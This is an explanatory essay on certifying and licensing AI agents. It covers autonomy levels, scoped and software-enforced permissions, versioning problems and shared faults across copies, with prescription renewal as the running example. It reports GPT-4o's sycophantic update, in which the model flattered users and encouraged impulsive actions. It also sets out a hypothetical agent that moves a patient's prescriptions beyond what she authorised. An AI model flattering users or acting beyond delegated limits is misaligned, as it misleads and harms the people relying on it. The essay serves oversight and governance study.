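How much freedom an agent gets can depend on more than its skill. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), ExxonMobil staff describe two of the company's agents, each held one level of autonomy below what it can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data and could do whole jobs alone, but a human approves the consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year and may only give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

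The Digital Apprentice rule would need a similar adjustment, because a 5% correction rate that is acceptable for appointment reminders may be far too high for anti-clotting drugs. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) does something like this by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy.

Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that a certifier should check whether an agent "completes the task within authorized limits and leaves a reviewable record". Suppose a patient asks an agent to renew one prescription, and it also moves all her other prescriptions to a cheaper pharmacy. The agent might pass a test that checks only results, since she got her tablets, but it would fail one that checks whether it stayed within its limits.

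Zhang and Xu, writing about agents that use people's online accounts, would certify each task separately, so permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for them. The standard would be higher for actions that are irreversible, involve a lot of money or could harm someone else. Unlike an ordinary certification, their certificate would give its holder a right, because a website could not turn away a certified agent merely for being automated.

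This makes the choice of certifier important. The website knows its own systems best but may want to keep out rivals, while a government agency has less reason to favour anyone but may be slow. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public oversight, especially where the website competes with the agent's developer. Their case for certification rests on an economic model with illustrative values, and they say the model does not settle who should certify.

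A permission also needs precise terms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends naming the resource, the allowed operation, any limits on values, the expiry date and the approval required. An agent that passes work to a second agent should not be able to give it more authority than the user intended. A permission for prescription renewals might cover one patient and one drug, at the same dose and for at most 90 days' supply, and be valid until Friday.

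*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) emphasises that writing such terms into the agent's instructions doesn't enforce them, because the agent may not follow its instructions. The software that carries out the action has to enforce the limit. If the pharmacy's system rejects every renewal above the existing dose, an agent that requests one by mistake can't get it.

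### What a licence would attach to

A carpenter's licence or card belongs to a person, who usually changes little within a week, but an AI product may change substantially in that time. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

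OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update had done well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

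Because the name "GPT-4o" never changed, a licence issued to it would have stayed valid from one Wednesday to the next, even though patients would have been using a different version on the Saturday in between. The Saturday version might have been too willing to agree with a patient who insisted that her doctor had doubled her dose.

Naming the exact version of the model would solve that problem but not the opposite one, where the product changes around the same model. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to three changes in the product: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Customers who used the same models without the product were unaffected. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the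 complaints at first, but a broader set later showed that the instruction about length had caused a 3% drop on one measure.

A regulator could attach a licence to the model, the configured system, the firm that deploys it or the task:

| The licence names | Does it lapse when the developer updates the model? | When somebody edits the instructions? | When another firm's clinic installs the system? |
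|---|---|---|---|
| The model version | Yes | No | No |
| The configured system | Yes | Yes | Only if it also names the setting |
| The deploying firm | No | No | Yes |
| The task | No | No | No |

Proposals for clinical AI differ on what to license. Bressman's plan would license the base model, while Cicero's bill would license the company that operates the service. Because a regulator can test a system but can't fine it, a licence probably has to name both the system and the company, along with the task. It might allow a particular chain of clinics to use one version of an agent, with specified instructions and tools, to renew prescriptions for certain drugs.

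Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, take a similar view of decisions inside companies. They assess each use in its setting, including the people, data and tools involved. A change to any of these triggers a targeted reassessment. A company could reuse old evidence for a new use if it still applied, but the new use would need its own permission. They illustrate the method with a fictional bank and say nobody has yet validated it in practice.

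A narrow licence could delay fixes because somebody has to look at every change. Feng and colleagues' faster review for minor changes would help, but somebody would have to decide which changes are minor, and OpenAI had thought its update was minor.

A digital apprentice makes this harder still, because it is supposed to change. Each correction goes into a memory that can alter its answers within hours, even though the underlying model stays the same. Two clinics that start with identical agents will soon have different ones. A certificate tied to a fixed configuration would lapse almost at once, unless it covered how the agent learns and set limits on the results. Weber and Taneja's continual monitoring suits such an agent better than a one-off certificate, provided the reviewers stay alert.

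### One false pass, many copies

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of candidates. If 1,000 clinics each hire a pharmacist who passed, about 50 will have one who should have failed. If all 1,000 install the same AI system, which takes the test once, there is a 95% chance that no clinic has an unfit system and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average is 50 clinics either way, but a health service could cope with 50 bad pharmacists much more easily than with 1,000 clinics making the same mistake.

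Copies of a model share tendencies, so a patient with an unusual kidney condition may get the same bad advice at every clinic she tries, and a second opinion from another copy adds little. Their answers can still differ, because their settings vary and many models include some randomness. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. A licensing body could limit the damage by releasing each new version to a few clinics first. It would also need a way to stop every copy of a faulty version, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless cars.

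Shared faults are also easier to find. If each of the 1,000 clinics handles ten renewals a day and the system makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 renewals, a single clinic will see an error about every 100 days and may blame bad luck. Together, the clinics will see about ten a day, so the pattern will be obvious to anyone who collects their reports.

Testing gets much cheaper too, because copies of an AI system could work through 3,000 prescription cases in parallel. Doctors would have to agree on the right answers only once. The regulator could then rerun the same cases after every update and immediately see any that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

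*Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents earn a level of autonomy for each class of task by meeting a standard on a fixed set of tests. The system automatically demotes an agent that does worse on a rerun, for example after a model upgrade. This avoids some of the problems with the Digital Apprentice rule, because a fixed test does not depend on how alert a reviewer is. The regulator would still have to keep the test cases secret and replace some of them regularly.

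But rerunning old tests finds only the faults they were designed to detect. Rerunning OpenAI's existing tests on GPT-4o would not have revealed its sycophancy, because none of them measured it. The trial with real users was also misleading, because people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them. The best warning came from a few expert testers who thought that something was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them.
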